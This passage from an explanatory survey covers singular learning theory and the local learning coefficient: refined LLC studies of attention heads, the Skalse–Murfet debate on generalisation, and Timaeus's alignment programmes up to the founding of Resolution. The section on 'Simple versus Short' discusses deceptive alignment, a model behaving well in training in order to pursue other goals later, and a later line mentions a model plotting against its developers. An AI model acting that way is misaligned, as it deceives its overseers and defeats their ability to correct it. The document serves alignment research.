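An LLC for the whole network can show that something changed, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore modified the LLC in two ways. They measured a single attention head by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. They measured what the weights contribute on a particular kind of data, such as computer code, by computing the loss on that data alone.

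They applied these refined LLCs to the same two-layer language model. The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, and the groups matched a separate classification based on what the heads do. Second-layer heads with simple functions, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower LLCs than those that had memorised many common token sequences.

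The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but on code one head's LLC was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC, these tended to involve punctuation and other syntax. This is stronger evidence than a match found after the fact, because they used the LLC to form the hypothesis and then confirmed it with a different method.

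The refined measurements may also help explain LM3. Until about that stage, the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model. Wang and colleagues suspected that the two layers then begin to work together on more complex sequences, displacing some of what the heads had learned about simple ones. To test this, they measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only patterns that such a model can produce. From around LM3, these LLCs fell relative to the heads' LLCs on ordinary text. On the generated text, the LLCs of the first-layer heads that handle common sequences began to fall during LM3, while those of the second-layer heads rose. This is consistent with a reorganisation between the layers, and other interpretability methods also gave evidence of a circuit for common sequences that spans both.

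It does not settle why the LLC of the whole network fell, and the 2025 revision of the original paper still leaves LM3 as a question for further study. Wang and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that LLC values in transformers are accurate, though they have reason to think the ordering of the heads is right. Their paper extends the original work with largely the same group and the same kind of model, so it is not an independent replication.

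### Independent work

Research that did not use the LLC supports the idea that a network can change while its loss barely moves. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied small transformers on algorithmic tasks, where the loss often stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply. During the flat period, the models often developed an interpretable partial solution. Their outputs also tended to be repetitive, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. A stage detector would need to find this kind of hidden progress, but the study does not show whether the LLC would find it.

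In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (December 2025), Lakkapragada tested whether singular learning theory can predict how long a transition takes. Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 showed grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Lakkapragada borrowed a formula from chemistry, in which reaction rates depend exponentially on energy, and proposed that the delay before grokking depends similarly on the change in free energy. The trend was in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak.

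The same test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on how the program identified transitions in the loss curve. Neither experiment used plateaus in the LLC to find stages, so the results are not evidence for or against the method of Hoogland's group. They are also an imperfect test of the chemical analogy, because reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states. Lakkapragada measured the difference between the states and left estimating the barrier to future work.

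## The dispute over what the theory can do for alignment

Timaeus studied the developmental stages of small transformers in order to contribute to alignment. In its February 2024 progress report, Timaeus wrote that people should judge its basic research by that contribution, and described what it expected to contribute.

Timaeus's main project for 2024 was automated circuit discovery. The existing tools could detect when a circuit formed, and Timaeus wanted new ones that could also find where the circuit is in the network, what it does and how it connects to other circuits. It expected to know by mid-year whether this was feasible.

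Timaeus also announced two longer programmes. The first, structural generalization, would study which internal structures are involved when a model's predictions change on new kinds of input. Timaeus expected this to lead eventually to mechanistic anomaly detection, noticing from a model's internal workings that it is producing an answer in an unusual way. The second, the geometry of program synthesis, would study inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Timaeus expected this to improve understanding of goal-directedness and power-seeking.

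Both longer programmes assume that the theory can reveal something about how a network will behave on unseen inputs. The main argument about this on the Alignment Forum had already taken place under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post from 19 November 2023 (Skalse, 2023).

### Whether the theory explains generalisation

Skalse began by asking why training favours simple functions. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new images, even though it has enough freedom to fit the training images in many ways that would fail on new ones. Redundant parameters do not remove this freedom, because such networks can often fit randomly labelled images too. Training must therefore favour simple functions over the others that fit the data.

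SLT seems to offer an answer. The posterior eventually concentrates where λ is low, and if a low λ means a simple function, Bayesian learning favours simple functions. Skalse's objection was that nothing in the theorems connects a low λ to a simple function. To show this, Skalse proposed a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ1 + θ2θ3x + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x³ + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15x⁴

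Given the single data point (1, 1), the simplest fit is the constant f(x) = 1. Skalse argued that this model would instead favour a higher power such as x⁴, because its parameters can vary in more ways around that solution without changing the function.

The example does not quite work. If the data determine the whole polynomial, the loss near a solution behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. Each error adds 1/2 to λ, whether the product of parameters has to equal 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the family. If the data contain only the point (1, 1), the loss constrains only f(1), and λ is 1/2 at every solution.

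Replying in the comments, Murfet was unsure which function had the lower λ in this example, but agreed that in some models the more complicated function does. One such model, described by Lau and colleagues, blends a simple function with a random lookup table. Murfet explained that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting. Kolmogorov complexity is a different quantity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

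Another commenter argued that in real networks, unlike in the polynomial model, simpler functions have more degeneracy. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can move along the line without changing the function. Skalse thought simpler functions probably do have more degeneracy in neural networks, but considered this an extra assumption that the theory does not supply.

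Murfet then divided the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, which Murfet conceded SLT was far from explaining. In SLT, the expected error on new data for large n is about L0 + (λ + ν)/n, where L0 is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν is another quantity from the theory, the singular fluctuation. The second question can therefore be restated as why networks trained on natural data have low values of L0, λ and ν.

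Skalse called Murfet's account of what was missing "basically exactly what my criticism of SLT is". Murfet also accepted that introductory posts had led some readers to think the theory had solved the second question. By the end, the two agreed that the theory's promise lay in explaining phase transitions and training dynamics.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed a different claim, that SLT ignores both the prior and the way parameters map to functions. The learning coefficient λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and this map, and Skalse's own example relies on the map. Forré also pointed out that Watanabe's λ/n formula for the Bayesian error is a result about generalisation, but conceded that most people care about networks trained by SGD on limited data. The correction is right, but the theorems hold for good maps and bad ones, so they do not explain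 why the map in neural networks is a good one.

Skalse proposed instead to study the map from weights to functions directly. On this account, random weights produce a function of Kolmogorov complexity K with probability about 2^(−K), and SGD acts roughly like a random draw from the weights that fit the data. A commenter replied that 2^(−K) is an upper limit for any simple map, including those of polynomial models that generalise badly. The limit therefore does not explain why networks do better than other models.

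### What the geometry adds

An earlier Forum post, *My impression of singular learning theory*, described the bias towards simple functions without any geometry. A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of possible weight settings. If many of them produce the same function, that function needs few extra bits to specify and training is more likely to find it. One commenter said this idea "goes back to the 90s, no algebraic geometry required". The commenter thought SLT added only the claim that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates at the most singular points, where valleys of low loss cross, and saw no reason why SGD should go there.

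The discussion considered the model f(x) = θ1θ2x when the correct function is zero. Every point on either axis gives exactly this function, so counting the parameter settings that produce each function does not distinguish between these points. SLT singles out (0, 0), where the axes cross. The post's author asked why this matters if the function is the same. Another commenter answered that training may stop before it reaches the minimum. If both parameters are off by 0.01, the slope θ1θ2 is 0.0001 near (0, 0) but about 0.01 near (0, 1).

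SLT also has a practical advantage because researchers can at least estimate the LLC by sampling, while nobody can count the parameter settings that make a real network compute a given function. One reply noted that defining λ through volume takes only calculus.

### Large networks and finite data

Skalse's other main objection was that SLT describes the limit of infinite data, where generalisation is not a mystery because classical learning theory already guarantees that a model class of limited flexibility will come close to its best possible error given enough examples. A commenter replied that real networks perform much better than the classical theory guarantees. Murfet thought that whether the limit was useful was an empirical question. The free energy formula had worked at a few hundred samples in the toy model of superposition, but nobody knew whether it would help with large language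 models.

Vaintrob later developed the objection in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*. Watanabe's theorems fix the number of parameters and let the number of samples grow. Real networks have very many parameters, and in the worst case the number of samples needed for the formula to hold could be exponential in some power of the parameter count.

The theorems also depend on exact singularities, and a tiny change in the loss can remove one. For example, the loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2, because the second term dominates close to the minimum. The difference appears only when the tolerance falls below about one millionth. Above that, the second loss behaves much like the first, so an estimate from limited data could be close to 1/4 even though the true coefficient is 1/2.

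Vaintrob gave two examples in which the singular approximation fails. The first is networks that learn modular addition, where another method, taken from physics, correctly predicts the free energy in the regime studied, and no single singularity controls the result. The second is approximating a weight matrix by a product of smaller ones. SLT gives a clear prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, the singular values decrease gradually with no clear gap between large and small, and treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong free energy.

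Vaintrob nevertheless praised Timaeus's experiments, which measure how a network's loss responds to random disturbance, much as a physicist measures heat capacity. On this view, the measurements are informative whether or not singularities explain the response, so the LLC curves of 2024 can be useful even if they do not confirm SLT.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

A common objection to SLT is that it describes Bayesian learning, while engineers use gradient descent. Skalse did not share this objection because he believed the two were similar in practice. Murfet thought the difference was larger. Olli Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, from July 2024, explains why the difference could matter. Gradient descent makes only small local changes, so a barrier in the loss landscape can keep it from reaching a solution with higher posterior probability.

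The theorems concern an average over the posterior, whereas an engineer wants the test error of one trained network. Murfet discussed this problem at length with Daniel Filan in May 2024 on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024). Showing that the endpoints of many SGD runs are distributed roughly like the posterior could connect the two, but nobody had shown this, and Murfet did not expect a proof soon.

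Filan raised the effect of the initial weights. Deep linear networks learn in steps when their initial weights are small, but not when they are large. The closest Bayesian counterpart to the initial weights is the prior, which affects only a term of the free energy that stops mattering as the dataset grows. Murfet suggested that this term could still be important at the dataset sizes people use in practice.

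Murfet thought the theory was most useful for comparing nearby solutions, such as a simpler next step in training and a more complex one that lowers the loss further. Researchers can test whether SGD reaches the solution that the posterior favors. Murfet also pointed out that the LLC is meaningful in itself because it describes how the loss changes when the weights are disturbed. If it keeps matching changes that other methods detect, researchers can use it without a proof about SGD. This argument supports the LLC as a measuring tool, but predicting which solutions training will find still requires an established link between SGD and the posterior.

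### Programs that tolerate errors

Such predictions matter for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger had reasoned about what training might produce by treating it as a search for short programs. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had criticised such arguments as overconfident. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet questioned the assumption that Bayesian learning favours short descriptions.

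The example uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program from a tape and runs it. Programs are made of separate symbols, so they have no loss landscape. Murfet created one by letting the machine misread each symbol with some probability. These probabilities vary continuously and serve as the parameters. An ordinary program is the point where they are all zero.

Suppose the machine reads one symbol, possibly many times in a run, and misreads it with a small probability x each time. If a single misreading can change the output, the probability of a wrong output is roughly proportional to x. If the program gives the right output despite any s misreadings, an error requires at least s + 1 of them, so its probability is at most of order x^(s+1). For small x this is much lower, so the loss is flatter around the program. Murfet proved that the lowest power of x in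 the loss is then at least s + 2.

A flatter loss adds less to λ. If the loss in one direction is x^(2k), it stays below a tolerance ε as long as |x| is below ε^(1/(2k)). The width of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/(2k)), so the direction adds 1/(2k) to λ. An ordinary quadratic loss (k = 1) adds 1/2, whereas x⁴ adds 1/4. With a tolerance of one millionth, x can reach 0.001 for the quadratic loss and about 0.03 for x⁴. In the same way, a symbol that tolerates s misreadings adds at most 1/(s + 2).

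Two programs of equal length and accuracy can have different learning coefficients (λ). Suppose ten symbols in one program each tolerate a single misreading, while the matching symbols in the other tolerate none. If each tolerant symbol adds 1/3 to λ and each of the others adds 1/2, the programs' λ values differ by about 1.7. With a million data points, the free energy formula then gives odds of about ten billion to one in favour of the tolerant program. A program can gain such tolerance by running several times and taking a majority vote, which makes it slower.

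So a deceptive model's short description is not enough to show that Bayesian learning would favour it. The result does not make deception unlikely either, since a deceptive program might also tolerate errors well. Murfet told Filan that the concern about deception might still be justified. In the post, Murfet also suggested that error tolerance could favour goal-directed systems, because an agent that controls its surroundings can make mistakes safely and so may need less precision in its own program.

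Murfet did not show that neural network training favours error tolerance, though backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head fails, may be a sign that it does. It was also unclear how much of a program's internal structure the geometry reflects. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) developed the mathematics further by relating the shape of the loss around a program to the patterns of errors that affect its output, but its results concern Turing machines, not trained networks.

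In March 2024, Murfet also expected that SLT could provide a correct version of the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, an October 2025 paper to which Murfet contributed, provides one for singular models. It proves that there is a two-part code whose excess length for large datasets involves the LLC. Such a code describes a model, then uses the model to describe the data. The paper also relates LLC estimates to practical methods of compressing networks.

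This restores a link between λ and description length, but the relevant length is that of the code for the weights and the data. Weights that tolerate errors need less precision, so they take fewer bits to encode. The paper is therefore consistent with the argument in *Simple versus Short* and does not revive the idea that the shortest program is favored.

### Murfet's case for the theory

Murfet at first doubted that SLT had anything to offer alignment, and said so when Gietelink Oldenziel asked. In the May 2024 interview, Murfet explained the change of mind with an argument from the alignment researcher Nate Soares that an AI system's capabilities may generalise further than its alignment.

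In Murfet's version, the structure of the data determines the structure of the model. Patterns that explain many examples, such as arithmetic or planning, may become deeply embedded. Developers currently align models mostly by changing the training data, for instance by adding human feedback, and the patterns they add may be shallower. If the model is later given very different data, it could keep its capabilities but lose the behaviour its developers wanted. Murfet hoped that SLT could eventually be used to measure which structures are deep and which are fragile, using new quantities alongside the LLC.

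Murfet called this a "motivating story" without much support yet, and found it hard to say exactly how it would be useful. Similarly, in Järviniemi's dialogue, one speaker is impressed by the transformer stages but asks what to do once the LLC shows that something has changed, and the other has to leave before answering.

Filan also asked whether a better theory of deep learning might speed up dangerous AI. Murfet was not very worried as long as capabilities kept improving without much theory, but would reconsider if progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it.

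### What became of the promises

Circuit discovery made the most progress. Wang and colleagues used refined LLCs to find a two-layer circuit, which Hoogland discussed in AXRP's *38.2 - Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024). The discovery was only partly automated, because the researchers still had to work out what the attention heads did.

The work closest to structural generalization, a study by Garrett Baker and colleagues at Timaeus, measures how a network responds to changes in its training distribution. Vaintrob praised the study. Its measurements could help detect anomalies but do not detect them by themselves. In the November 2024 interview, Hoogland told Filan that detecting a model's plan to turn on its developers was a question to answer "someday with a better-developed theory".

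Research on the geometry of program synthesis has produced theorems about Turing machines, but these do not explain why a trained network would pursue goals or seek power. Timaeus had called both this research and structural generalization multi-year programmes, so the lack of a finished result by 2026 does not refute them.

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute founded a nonprofit, Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. The founders include Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. The research directors will report to Irving. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want principled reasons to expect that it will be safe, and they plan to use AI to automate much of the research. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on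 hiring and computing needs.

SLT is one of several approaches in Resolution's plans, and the founders do not consider any of them highly likely to succeed alone. They write that SLT may provide "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. For that they look to scalable oversight, which uses methods such as debate between AI systems to help people judge work they could not check alone. This is a narrower role for SLT than Timaeus had in mind in February 2024, when it hoped the theory would also help explain goal-directedness. The founders describe the new organisation as Timaeus and the institute's alignment team joining forces, but do not say in their announcement whether Timaeus will continue separately.
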